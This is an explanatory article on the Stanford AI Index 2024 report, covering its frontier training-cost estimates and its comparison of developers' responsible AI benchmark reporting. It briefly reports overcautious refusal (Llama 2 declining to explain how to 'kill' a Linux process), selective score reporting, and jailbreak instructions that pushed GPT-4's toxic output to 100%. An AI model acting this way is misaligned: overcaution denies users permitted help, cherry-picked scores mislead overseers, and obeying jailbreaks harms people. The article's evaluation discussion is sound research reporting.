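# The AI Index 2024 report: frontier training costs and responsible AI

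## What the AI Index is and how the 2024 edition was made

The AI Index is a yearly statistical report on artificial intelligence (AI) from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Its makers want to give policymakers, researchers, executives, journalists and the general public "unbiased, rigorously vetted, broadly sourced data" about AI. The seventh edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), came out on 15 April 2024 and mostly covers 2023. It estimates that the computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 cost about $78 million, and that for Google's Gemini Ultra about $191 million. It also reports that leading developers shared no standard set of tests for responsible behaviour.

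The report is 502 pages long, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Next Chapter for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a transcript of the launch event. Its nine chapters cover research and development, technical performance, responsible AI, the economy, science and medicine, education, policy, diversity and public opinion. It has ten short "takeaways" instead of an executive summary. NISO's *AI Index Report 2024 Reveals Accelerating Activity* (2024), a notice from an American standards body for libraries and publishers, lists them.

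### Origins, people and money

The Index grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford programme in which a panel of experts assesses the field about every five years. *Now, Later, and Lasting* (2024), a paper on priorities for AI research, cites the computer scientist Eric Horvitz's 2014 plan for the programme and the panel reports of 2016 and 2021. A third panel report followed in November 2026. Five years is a long gap in this field, and the Index provides yearly data in between.

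Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, told the launch audience that a group first came together in 2017 to produce the AI Index. He had wanted to know what was happening with technical tests and in business, and "there was no way to find all of this". The first report was small. Stanford HAI's *The 2024 AI Index Report* (2024) lists an edition for every year from 2017 to 2024 except 2020, which makes the 2024 edition the seventh.

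A steering committee of eleven people leads the project. In 2024 its co-directors were Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, and Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International. Nestor Maslej of Stanford was research manager and editor-in-chief, and he and the research associate Loredana Fattorini did most of the work.

Clark was one of four committee members with a tie to a company that builds AI models. The other three were James Manyika at Google, Juan Carlos Niebles at Salesforce and Stanford, and Yoav Shoham, the Index's founding director, at AI21 Labs and Stanford. This was fairly new, as *The AI Index 2021 Report* (Zhang, Mishra, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2021) listed only Shoham with such a company. Clark was then at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, and Manyika was at the McKinsey Global Institute.

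The funding raises a similar question, because Google and OpenAI supported the Index and its team priced and compared their models. The edition's web page, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report* (2024), lists both as supporting partners, along with the data company Quid, the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, and the National Science Foundation, a US government agency. It gives no amounts. Clark is named among the contributors to the chapter that compares Anthropic's model with its rivals'.

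How much should this worry a reader? Stanford HAI prints all of these ties openly, and none of them shows that anybody bent a figure. They matter least where an outsider can repeat the work from public documents, and more where the result rests on somebody's selection. There was a case of that in the previous edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), where the steering committee picked by hand which large models to analyse. (A smaller disclosure: in 2024 the team used ChatGPT and Claude, products of OpenAI and Anthropic, to tighten and copy-edit its drafts.)

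### Models, chips and tests

Much of the 2024 edition is about *models*. A model is a collection of numbers, called parameters, that determine how a computer turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Stanford HAI distinguishes a model, such as GPT-4, from an AI system, which is the program or product that people use, such as ChatGPT.

A model's parameters get their values during *training*, when a computer runs through a large body of data, compares the model's output with the correct one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to bring the next output closer. Language models usually train by predicting the next piece of a text. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, and Google's PaLM, from 2022, had 540 billion.

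Training a model takes arithmetic, which is supplied by *computing power* (often just "compute"). The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. A petaFLOP is a million billion FLOPs. AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, took about 470 petaFLOP to train. The original Transformer of 2017, whose design underlies nearly every modern language model, took about 7,400. Gemini Ultra took about 50 billion, more than a hundred million times as much as AlexNet.

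An ordinary processor would take far too long to do such a job, so developers use *AI chips*, which carry out many of these operations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first used for video games; AlexNet helped make them standard in AI research. A useful measure of the work is the chip-hour, which is one AI chip working for one hour. A thousand chips running nonstop for thirty days would use 720,000 chip-hours.

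GPT-4 is a language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. Outsiders could use it but not download it. Gemini Ultra was the largest model in Google's Gemini family, which was announced in December 2023 and handles images and sound as well as text. Both were among the most capable models that year, but newer models have long since overtaken them.

Both are also *foundation models*, which are large models trained on broad data that people can put to many different uses. The Index team took its list of foundation models from Ecosystem Graphs, a public catalogue that Stanford researchers started in 2023. A *notable model* is one that the research group Epoch AI has selected for its database because it advanced the state of the art, is heavily cited, or has historical significance. The database goes back to the 1950s, so many notable models are too small or too specialised to count as foundation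 models. Stanford HAI admits that judging what counts as frontier research is "somewhat subjective" and that some models may be missing.

A *benchmark* is a fixed, published set of test items that researchers use to score and compare models. MMMU, a benchmark introduced in 2023, has more than 11,000 questions from six disciplines, some with pictures, tables or chemical structures. Because the items stay the same, two scores are comparable if the testers also ran the test in the same way.

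### Where the figures come from

Brynjolfsson described the Index at the Council on Foreign Relations event as a sort of repository, and most of its data do come from partners. Epoch AI supplied the data on notable models and training costs. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) supplied the counts of publications and patents. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, supplied the counts of open-source projects. Quid contributed to the chapters on the economy and public opinion. The job figures come partly from Lightcast, which gathers postings from more than 51,000 websites. The team took cases of harm or misuse from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports.

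Because the Index relies so heavily on partners' data, its figures change when a partner changes its method, even if nothing in the world has changed. CSET changed both its sources and its way of classifying AI papers between the 2023 and 2024 editions, and Stanford HAI warns readers to treat the publication numbers with caution. Epoch AI keeps adding old models to its database, so the totals for past years also change. The 2023 edition took its incident counts from a different collection, the AIAAIC Repository, so the two editions' incident figures do not form one series.

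The team supplemented this borrowed material with its own work, such as checking which benchmarks developers had reported and counting conference papers on responsible AI. The combined evidence falls into five kinds, which deserve different sorts of trust.

| Kind of evidence | Example from the 2024 edition | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | The cost of training GPT-4 | The rough size of a figure that a developer keeps private, if the assumptions hold |
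| Comparisons of documents | The benchmarks that five developers reported for their main models | What developers chose to publish, which may be less than what they did |
| Test scores | Results on MMMU | How well a model handled those items under those conditions |
| Counts | Patents, GitHub projects, AI incidents | Whether a recorded total is rising, through more events or better recording |
| Surveys | Polls by Ipsos and Pew; a questionnaire for companies | What people say they think or do |

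Test scores are probably the easiest of these to read too much into. Stanford HAI's 2023 edition cited research which found that bias scores for a language model tested on its own may not correlate with measures of how it treats different groups of people in an actual task. A good score on a bias benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how a product will treat people.

### What was new in 2024

In the introduction to the 2024 edition, Stanford HAI lists three additions: new estimates of training costs, detailed analyses of responsible AI, and "an entirely new chapter" on science and medicine. The 2023 edition contained a precursor to each.

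The closest precedent for the 2024 report's cost estimates was in the 2023 edition. For that edition, the Index's own research team estimated the cost of training 23 large models, from GPT-2 to BLOOM, an open model from an international research group. The team based its estimates on the hardware and training time that developers had disclosed. Where the training time was missing, the team calculated it from the hardware's speed, the amount of computation and the share of the hardware's capacity in use. It labelled each figure as a mid-range estimate, a probable overestimate or a probable underestimate.

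In 2024 Epoch AI took over the research, led by Ben Cottier and Robi Rahman, and extended the estimates to models from 2023. It also revised the estimates for older models, raising PaLM's from about $8 million to about $12.4 million. Rahman had already worked on the 2023 edition and was still an affiliated researcher of the Index, so the new figures are better read as a second, more thorough attempt than as an outside check on the first.

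The Index team uses "responsible AI" as an umbrella term for privacy and data governance, transparency and explainability, security and safety, and fairness. The Index's coverage of the subject had been growing for years. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues gave about ten pages to "Ethical Challenges of AI Applications" and complained that AI ethics lacked benchmarks. Helen Ngo of the AI company Hugging Face wrote the 43-page chapter in the 2023 edition, "Technical AI Ethics", much of which was about bias in language and image models. Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford, wrote the 54-page chapter in the 2024 edition, "Responsible AI".

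The chapter's content changed along with its title. Reuel's chapter defines each of its terms using the example of an imaginary medical platform, then covers each area in turn, with a special section on elections. Two of its main pieces of evidence had no counterpart in the 2023 chapter. One is a comparison of the benchmarks that developers reported. The other is a survey of more than 1,000 organisations, each with at least $500 million in revenue, that Stanford researchers ran with the consulting firm Accenture. The new chapter omits some of the 2023 material, including a section on AI ethics in China.

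The chapter on science and medicine is the closest to being entirely new. In the 2023 edition, the subject had a two-page section in the technical performance chapter, with four examples, such as an AI system that controlled the hot plasma in a fusion reactor. The 2024 chapter has 29 pages and describes more such systems, including GraphCast for weather forecasting and GNoME for discovering materials. It also adds scores on a test of medical knowledge and the number of AI-related medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration approved each year.

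The 2024 edition also replaced the 2023 term "significant machine learning systems" with "notable machine learning models". Both terms refer to Epoch AI's database. It replaced "large language and multimodal models" with foundation models, and drew these from Ecosystem Graphs rather than the steering committee's own selection.

More than one version of the 2024 edition is in circulation. A notice on Dawson College's website, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, points to a file that Stanford stored under April 2024. A later file dates from May, and on 29 May the team also posted the work to a public archive of research papers as *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024). The co-directors' letter reports GPT-4's "mean win rate" on HELM, a Stanford collection of benchmarks, as 0.97 on the Stanford HAI web page but 0.96 in the May file. The mean win rate is roughly the share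 of other models that a model beats, averaged over the tests.

Maslej's release article of 15 April, Stanford HAI's *Inside The New AI Index* (2024), gives the same headline training costs as the May file, $78 million and $191 million. At least one error remains in the May file, which gives the share of Americans who were more worried than excited about AI in 2022 as 37% in the ten takeaways and 38% in the highlights of the public opinion chapter.

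## How the training costs were estimated, and how far to trust them

AI companies rarely publish what they spend on training. The figures of $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Gemini Ultra are outsiders' estimates of what a customer would have paid a cloud company to rent the same chips for the same number of hours. They cover only the final training run, the single long computation that produces the released model, and exclude the cost of experiments, failed attempts, staff and data.

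### From chips to a rental bill

Cottier and Rahman began with Epoch AI's database. They kept the 138 models released since September 2015 whose training took more computation than the median for their time. Only 48 of these had enough public information for a cost estimate, according to the appendix of the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*.

For each of the 48, they needed the type of chip, the number of chips, the training time and the utilization, which is the share of a chip's top speed that the developer achieved. They took these from papers, press releases and technical reports. If the training time was missing, they could calculate the chip-hours from the total computation, much as the Index team had done for the 2023 edition, but the result depends on the utilization. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the database, puts typical utilization in large runs at 30–50%, so a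 wrong guess within that range can change the result by up to two thirds.

The prices came from archived copies of the price lists of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Cottier and Rahman matched each developer with its likely supplier (Microsoft for OpenAI, for instance) and looked for the price shortly before training began. If they found none, they used the same chip at another date or from another company. They chose the rate for customers who commit to three years, which looks odd for a run of about three months. But the custom quotes they requested from cloud companies showed that real prices can be well below the public ones, and the three-year rate seemed closest to what a developer would pay. The formula is then very simple:

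*training cost = chip-hours × rental price per chip-hour*

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the figures needed to calculate the training cost of its V3 model, released in December 2024. Its technical report lists 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed $2 an hour, for a total of $5.576 million. DeepSeek noted that this total excludes its earlier research and experiments.

In inflation-adjusted dollars, the method gives a training cost of $930 for the original Transformer of 2017 and $191.4 million for Gemini Ultra, about 200,000 times as much. The rise was uneven. The estimate for Meta's Llama 2 70B, from 2023, is $3.9 million, a little less than for GPT-3 three years earlier.

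The hard part of estimating a training cost is working out the chip-hours. For GPT-4, Epoch AI says it relied on "secondhand reporting" to make a rough estimate of the hardware and training time, and it gives GPT-4 as an example of a "speculative" entry. That is its lowest grade of confidence, for values that could be off by a factor of about 31 either way. The grade is set by the most uncertain of three values: computation, model size and dataset size. The 2024 edition describes its sources as publications, press releases and technical reports, which makes the GPT-4 estimate, its most famous number, sound better sourced than it is.

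### Rent, or wear and tear?

About seven weeks after the 2024 edition, the same researchers used a different method to estimate the cost of the same kind of training runs. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated how much value the hardware loses during training. The study was not an independent check, because Loredana Fattorini and Nestor Maslej of the AI Index were co-authors and an AI Index grant paid for it.

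Chips lose value mainly because better ones arrive. Cottier and colleagues assumed a loss of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or about 28%. A chip's value when training starts is then:

*start value = purchase cost × 10^(−0.14 × years since the chip became available)*

The purchase cost includes the chip's share of the server and the network. The training run uses up a slice of this value:

*amortized cost ≈ start value per chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10*

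In this approximation, a chip loses about 32% of its value per year (0.14 × ln 10), spread over 8,760 hours. Cottier and colleagues then added the cost of electricity, which brought the estimates to $40 million for GPT-4 and $30 million for Gemini Ultra.

Neither publication gives the chip-hours or the hourly price for these two models, but both can be roughly estimated for GPT-4. Most outside analysts believe OpenAI used Nvidia's A100 chip. If so, the paper's inputs imply a cost of about $30,600 per chip, including its share of the server and network, and the $800 million that Cottier and colleagues give for GPT-4's hardware would have bought roughly 26,000 chips. Lee (2025) reports in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the run took 90 to 100 days. That makes about 60 million chip-hours, so a cost of $78.4 million works out to about $1.30 per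 chip-hour.

The second method estimates the cost of the same run from the value the chips lost during training. The A100 had been available for about 1.75 years when training began, so each chip was worth about $17,400. Over around 95 days of use, each lost 8% of that value, or $38 million for the whole cluster. Electricity brings the total to the published figure of about $40 million. Both methods' estimates use the same guess about chip-hours, so an error in that guess would throw both off in the same proportion.

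Gemini Ultra's estimated cost falls much further, from $191 million to $30 million, because Google trained it on its own chips, called TPUs, and the rental price is what Google charges other people. Google does not sell TPUs, so Cottier and colleagues had to guess what one costs the company. They made two guesses for the TPU v4: $2,203, based on the cost of manufacturing, and $12,119, based on the price of a graphics chip with the same performance. They used the geometric mean, $5,176, which is about a third of the $15,000 that an A100 sold for in 2020.

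The same thing happens with Google's older models. The amortized costs below come from a list that Epoch AI has maintained since the paper was published.

| Model | Developer | Year | Cloud-price estimate | Amortized cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa Large | Facebook and University of Washington | 2019 | $160,000 | $90,000 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | $4.3 million | $2 million |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 2021 | $6.4 million | $4 million |
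| LaMDA | Google | 2022 | $1.3 million | $200,000 |
| PaLM | Google | 2022 | $12.4 million | $3 million |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2023 | $78.4 million | $40 million |
| Gemini Ultra | Google | 2023 | $191.4 million | $30 million |

The rental estimate is about twice the amortized cost for other companies' models, but four to seven times the amortized cost for Google's. Much of Google's gap depends on the assumed cost of a TPU. With the higher guess of $12,119, Gemini Ultra's amortized cost would more than double to over $60 million, making the model again more expensive than GPT-4. The reversed order of the two models is therefore weak evidence about which company spent more.

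### Five prices for one model

The 2024 edition mentions that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the cost of training GPT-4 at over $100 million. An outside estimate is about $500 million. These figures differ from the $78 million estimate mostly because they cover different things.

Altman did not say what his figure included. It fits well if it covered the model's whole development and not just the final training run. Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the computation of its final run, and they put the cost of GPT-4's whole development at $90 million for hardware, excluding staff. Across the four models they studied this way, hardware accounted for 47–64% of development cost and staff, including their shares in the company, for 29–49%. If GPT-4 was in that range, its development cost between about $140 million and $190 million.

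The staff cost figure is uncertain, though. Cottier and colleagues counted the 284 contributors to GPT-4, assumed that a typical contributor spent about a fifth of their working time on it, and estimated pay from data on Google engineers and the wider industry.

The estimate of half a billion dollars includes the purchase of all the hardware, plus running costs and salaries while OpenAI designed and trained the model. Its author also estimated that renting the hardware for the final run alone would have cost about $60 million, which is not far from the AI Index's number. Cottier and colleagues put the cost of buying the hardware higher, at $800 million, or twenty times their amortized cost. The purchase price is useful for judging who can afford to train a frontier model, but it is a poor measure of what one model used up, since the owner still has the chips afterwards.

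The $40 million estimate for GPT-4 may be closer to Microsoft's cost than to OpenAI's. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI owned no significant amount of computing hardware in 2024 and relied on Microsoft's data centres. If that was already true in 2022, when OpenAI trained GPT-4, OpenAI would have paid a rental price, at whatever discount the two companies had agreed.

### Errors and checks

Cottier and colleagues' 90% ranges for amortized cost run from 0.3 to 4 times the estimate for models trained on graphics chips, and from 0.2 to 5 times for those trained on TPUs. That puts GPT-4 between $12 million and $160 million, and Gemini Ultra between $6 million and $150 million. The rental estimates also use the chip-hours, which alone could be off by a factor of three. The 2024 edition gives no ranges in its section on cost, and one of its charts gives GPT-4's cost to the dollar, as $78,352,034.

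The two methods can be checked against developers' own figures for only two models, and a different method came closer for each. BLOOM's developers reported 1.16 million chip-hours and a cost of about $3 million, including experiments. The final run used 37% of the project's energy, which suggests that it cost about $1.2 million. Cottier and colleagues' amortized method gave $0.8 million, which was closer than the $2 million from their rental method. For Meta's OPT-175B, the developers' logbook gives 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour for the whole cluster, or $1.98 million. The rental estimate of $1.5 million was 25% too low, and the amortized estimate of $700,000 was 65% too low.

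These two cases are fairly reassuring about the prices. But both developers had published their hardware use, so the cases don't test the least certain part of the GPT-4 estimate, working out the chip-hours from secondhand reports. Both models were also far cheaper to train than GPT-4.

The growth rate is more reliable than any single cost estimate. Among models that ranked in the top ten for computation when they came out, Cottier and colleagues found that costs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 using the amortized method (90% range 2.0 to 2.9) and 2.5 using rental prices. An error that affects every model equally, such as a wrong markup on servers, doesn't change the growth rate. A wrong guess about GPT-4 alone would have little effect because it is one of dozens of models in the calculation.

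### What readers made of the numbers

The estimates soon appeared without their qualifications. In one sentence of the 2024 edition's chapter highlights, GPT-4 used "an estimated $78 million worth of compute", but Gemini Ultra "cost $191 million". A popular chart on the data site Voronoi described the costs as estimates from cloud rental prices, but also included the line "it cost over $78 million to train GPT-4". On the forum LessWrong, one reader of an Epoch announcement offered a "minor correction" to its $40 million figure for GPT-4, because Altman had confirmed more than $100 million. The reader treated an amortized cost for the final run and an undefined total as the same measure, which is an easy mistake because both are called "training cost".

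Stanford HAI concluded from the figures that rising costs have "effectively excluded universities" from developing leading-edge foundation models of their own. This is very plausible for models the size of GPT-4. The choice of estimation method hardly matters here, since few university groups could raise either $40 million or $78 million.

The cost estimates are weaker evidence of why universities fell behind. The AI Index 2024 report dates industry's lead in notable models to 2014, but estimates that the Transformer cost $930 to train in 2017, so something other than the price of computing must have started the shift. High costs also did not shut academics out of large models altogether, since a research collaboration built BLOOM with a grant of about €3 million. The estimates show that frontier models moved out of universities' reach, but Stanford HAI did not examine how much of that was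 due to computing and how much to data, salaries or engineering staff.

### The billion-dollar run

Cottier and colleagues also forecast that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. They started from GPT-4's cost of $40 million in March 2023 and assumed growth of 2.4 times a year. Uncertainty in the growth rate alone gives a range of about $560 million to $2.3 billion.

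At first, actual costs exceeded the forecast. Epoch AI estimates the amortized cost of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, at $500 million, compared with about $310 million on the trend. Epoch AI's earlier *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* had projected $380 million for the most expensive run of 2025, with a range of $55 million to $1.5 billion.

The record cost then stopped rising. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 and puts the most expensive run at roughly ten times GPT-4's cost, or some $400–500 million. The trend would have given about $740 million by then. No run in these data cost a billion dollars, with 2027 only weeks away, but this is weak evidence against the forecast because Epoch AI's published list of costs has just one model from after August 2024, Grok 4 itself. A company may well have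 spent a billion dollars on a run without giving outsiders enough information to estimate it.

Rental prices need a separate test. Gemini Ultra's $191 million, growing 2.5 times a year, would have passed $1 billion in the autumn of 2025. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4 took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, at roughly $2 an hour, and so would have cost $490 million to rent. By this measure Grok 4 was well behind the trend. The depreciation method also gave $490 million, so the twofold gap of 2024 is no fixed rule for converting one kind of estimate into the other. (xAI's public statements, the main source for those hours, were often vague.)

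The cost of the final training run has become a poor guide to what it takes to compete. According to Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only about a tenth of it went on the final runs of released models. They found shares of 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending in stock market filings. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. These shares cover a company's whole research programme, so they do not directly contradict the multiple of 1.2 to 4 that Cottier and colleagues assumed for developing a single model. They do suggest that a budget for the final run alone would fall far short.

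### Cost as a legal threshold

Legislators have used the cloud-price method too. California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would at first have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, based on average cloud prices when training began. New York's RAISE Act combined the same two tests when the legislature passed it in June 2025, but it was later amended.

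Rental prices make sense for applying the law because anybody can look them up, and a company cannot avoid the law by owning cheap chips. Gemini Ultra's training cost is well above $100 million at cloud prices but would be far below it with amortized costs. The law would not have covered the model either way, because Epoch AI estimates that its training took 5 × 10^25 operations, half the other threshold of 10^26. GPT-4 would have fallen below both thresholds. Grok 4, with an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations and a rental cost of $490 million, would have met both.

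## What developers reported about responsible AI

The AI Index 2024 report estimated training costs, which developers keep private, but based its other main finding on what developers chose to publish. Developers of the best-known models mostly reported scores on the same tests of general ability, but they did not report results on a common set of tests for responsible behaviour.

In *Responsible AI*, Reuel (2024) defines the four areas that the Index groups under that name. *Privacy and data governance* covers people's right to confidentiality and to consent to the use of their data, along with an organization's rules for data security and quality. *Transparency and explainability* means openly sharing how a developer built and runs a system, and being able to give understandable reasons for its decisions. *Security and safety* means protecting a system from attack, limiting harm from misuse,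 and handling risks in the system itself, such as made-up facts. *Fairness* means avoiding bias and discrimination and considering the different needs of the people affected.

This is much broader than what the benchmarks cover. The five responsible AI tests in Reuel's comparison measure truthfulness, toxic language and social bias, but not privacy, transparency or resistance to attack.

### Five models, fourteen tests

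Reuel picked one flagship model from each of five developers: OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's Gemini and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B. The comparison records which of nine general and five responsible AI benchmarks each developer had reported. The general ones include MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. These are the other five:

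| Benchmark | What it measures | Reported for |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Whether a model gives true answers to 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions | GPT-4, Llama 2, Claude 2 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | How toxic a model's text is when it continues a given opening | GPT-4, Gemini |
| ToxiGen | Whether a model produces hateful language about any of 13 minority groups | Llama 2 |
| BOLD | Whether the tone of a model's text varies by race, gender, religion, politics or profession, over 23,679 prompts from Wikipedia | Llama 2 |
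| BBQ | Whether a model relies on harmful stereotypes when it answers questions | Claude 2, Gemini |

Mistral AI reported results on none of the five responsible AI benchmarks. Across all the developers, 9 of the 25 possible responsible AI results were reported (36%), compared with 35 of 45 for general ability (78%). Without Mistral 7B, the gap narrows but remains, at 45% against 72%.

The developers' own papers confirm this. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives results for TruthfulQA, RealToxicityPrompts and six of the nine general benchmarks. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes using TruthfulQA, ToxiGen and BOLD, and Google's *Gemini* (2023) discusses BBQ and RealToxicityPrompts. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) gives scores on all nine general benchmarks but none of the five responsible AI benchmarks.

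Still, five models is a small sample, and the percentages depend on which tests Reuel included. The responsible AI rows are popular benchmarks. The chapter also tracks how many research papers mentioned each one in 2023, from 369 for TruthfulQA down to 75 for BBQ. Google also used Winogender and WinoBias, two bias tests that aren't on the list. The columns aren't fully independent either. Jiang and colleagues set out to beat Llama 2 and ran the general benchmarks on both models, which helps explain why those two columns are full. It also suggests that general tests spread so easily because developers need them to show that a new model beats a rival's.

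### Empty cells and filled cells

An empty cell means that the developer didn't publish a score, but it may still have tested the model in other ways. Reuel notes that all five developers mentioned internal tests. Jiang and colleagues tried 175 unsafe prompts on Mistral 7B, which declined every one when given their recommended safety instructions. OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts try to make GPT-4 misbehave. Google wrote its own harmful prompts in 12 languages and gave independent groups access to Gemini Ultra for several weeks.

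Outsiders can learn little from the results of these internal tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content, but it was comparing two of its own models on its own prompts. Google reported "sequential improvement" in how often its models broke its content policies but gave no rate.

Even when two developers report results on the same benchmark, the results may not be comparable. OpenAI and Google both have a tick for RealToxicityPrompts, but OpenAI reported that 0.73% of outputs from the finished GPT-4 were toxic, while Google reported an average toxicity score of around 6% during Gemini's initial training, before the later training meant to make it safer. These figures can't be used to rank the models because one is a share of outputs and the other is an average score.

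Even a single model's result depends heavily on the prompts and instructions it receives. *DecodingTrust* (2023), an assessment of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, also used RealToxicityPrompts, which has about 100,000 prompts. For GPT-4, it reported a 0.3% probability of toxic output on harmless prompts and 31% on toxic ones. With added instructions designed to make the model misbehave, the probability rose to 100% on both types of prompt.

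The general benchmarks have the same weakness. GPT-4 and Mistral 7B both get a tick for GSM8K, but their scores of 92.0% and 52.2% come from different procedures. OpenAI showed GPT-4 five worked examples and had included some of the benchmark's training problems in the model's training data. Jiang and colleagues showed Mistral 7B eight examples and used the most common of its eight answers to each problem.

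Kevin Roose made this point about AI testing in general in a New York Times column, which ran in India as DT Next's *The next wave*. Drawing on the AI Index and an interview with its editor, Nestor Maslej, Roose complained that companies were "essentially grading their own homework". He called for government testing programmes and for companies to work with outside evaluators. On this view, the 35 ticks for general ability are less impressive than they look, and agreeing on the names of the tests is only a first step.

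### Why did developers report different tests?

Reuel offers three possible explanations: the older tests had become too easy, new ones kept appearing without clear rules for reporting them, or developers published only the scores that made them look good.

There is some evidence for the first. Google found that accuracy on most of its bias datasets quickly rose to nearly 99%, a level at which a test can hardly distinguish between good models. But developers usually publish such high scores anyway. OpenAI reported 95.3% for GPT-4 on HellaSwag and 96.3% on the ARC Challenge, two of the general benchmarks in Reuel's table.

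The second explanation doesn't fit these five tests well, because they came out between 2020 and 2022 and MMLU also dates from 2020. Newer tests kept coming out, which may have divided developers' attention, but the general benchmarks had newer competitors too.

Selective reporting is plausible but very hard to check, because the evidence would be unpublished scores. In Axios' *Responsible AI's yardstick mess* (2024), Maslej described a clear lack of standardization and said "we don't know why", though "some of it could be cherry-picking". Axios wrote that businesses and individual users had little basis for choosing a provider that suited their values.

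One objection is that the missing scores may not matter much. If models do better on these tests simply because they are better at everything, a TruthfulQA score adds little information to an MMLU score. Google suggested something similar in *Gemini*, that greater language ability may itself reduce the harms its bias tests measure.

OpenAI's results on TruthfulQA suggest otherwise. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5, but before its final stage of training it was only slightly better on TruthfulQA. The large improvement came after that stage, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rate a model's answers and further training steers it towards the kind they prefer. So general ability wasn't enough, at least for this model. However, OpenAI hadn't checked whether the data for the final stage included TruthfulQA questions.

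### When two tests disagree

If every developer had reported the same test, buyers could have compared models, but the ranking might have depended on the test chosen. Two results in Reuel's chapter rank the same two model families in opposite orders.

The first is a leaderboard built on DecodingTrust's methods, which combines results on bias, privacy, machine ethics, resistance to manipulation and other qualities into one score. Claude 2 scored highest, at 84.52, and the best version of Llama 2 scored 74.72. The second is Do-Not-Answer, a public dataset for measuring safety risks, on which Llama 2 gave 3 harmful answers and Claude gave 16.

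Part of the disagreement may come from differences in model versions. The leaderboard tested the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 and two compressed copies of a larger version, which scored about 71 and 72. The Do-Not-Answer chart lists the models only as "Llama 2" and "Claude", so its Claude may not have been Claude 2.

The tests also reward different behavior. A test that only counts harmful answers doesn't penalize needless refusals, so a model that refuses nearly everything will do well on it. Llama 2 could be very cautious. When Jiang and colleagues asked its 13-billion-parameter chat version how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process, the model refused on ethical grounds with Meta's safety instructions switched on, but answered correctly without them.

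The two tests agree on another pair of models. GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-4 on the leaderboard (72.45 to 69.24), and ChatGPT, which presumably ran on GPT-3.5, gave fewer harmful answers than GPT-4 (14 to 23). A more capable model therefore isn't always safer. Reuel also reports that researchers found new attacks in 2023 that made safety-trained models produce harmful text or reveal training data, and that some of these worked on several companies' models.

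### Scoring openness

The chapter also includes the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Princeton and MIT released in October 2023. It scores developers' public information against 100 indicators, from the data and labour that went into a model to its effects after release. The average score for ten developers was 37 out of 100. Meta came first with 54 for Llama 2, and Amazon came last with 12 for Titan Text. Models whose parameters anyone can download averaged 51.3, and the rest averaged 30.9.

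The index measures disclosure rather than good conduct, so a developer can raise its score by disclosing more. For example, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of a later round, quotes Anthropic's own statement that its web crawler respects websites' instructions about what it may collect.

In the next round, in May 2024, the average score rose to 58. Reuel (2025), in *Responsible AI*, attributes most of the gain to reports in which developers disclosed information that had not been public. AI21 Labs' Jurassic-2 rose from 25 to 75 in about seven months, while GPT-4 rose from 48 to 49.

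In the 2025 round the average dropped to 40. Much of the drop comes from a change in which developers took part, though Stanford AI Index's *Responsible AI* (2026) presents it as companies becoming less transparent. The average for the nine developers in both rounds fell only from about 55 to 49. The five that left had averaged 63, and the four newcomers (xAI, Midjourney, Alibaba and DeepSeek) averaged about 22. The index's categories also changed, so even the comparison of the nine is rough.

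Among those nine, IBM's score rose from 64 to 95, while Meta's fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral AI's from 55 to 18. Meta and Mistral AI scored higher than OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in May 2024, but lower than all three in 2025.

### The 2025 and 2026 editions

The AI Index repeated its benchmark comparison in the next two editions, with seven models each time. Counting the ticks gives these totals:

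| Edition | General benchmarks | Responsible AI benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 35 of 45 (78%) | 9 of 25 (36%) |
| 2025 | 34 of 42 (81%) | 17 of 63 (27%) |
| 2026 | 36 of 63 (57%) | 5 of 63 (8%) |

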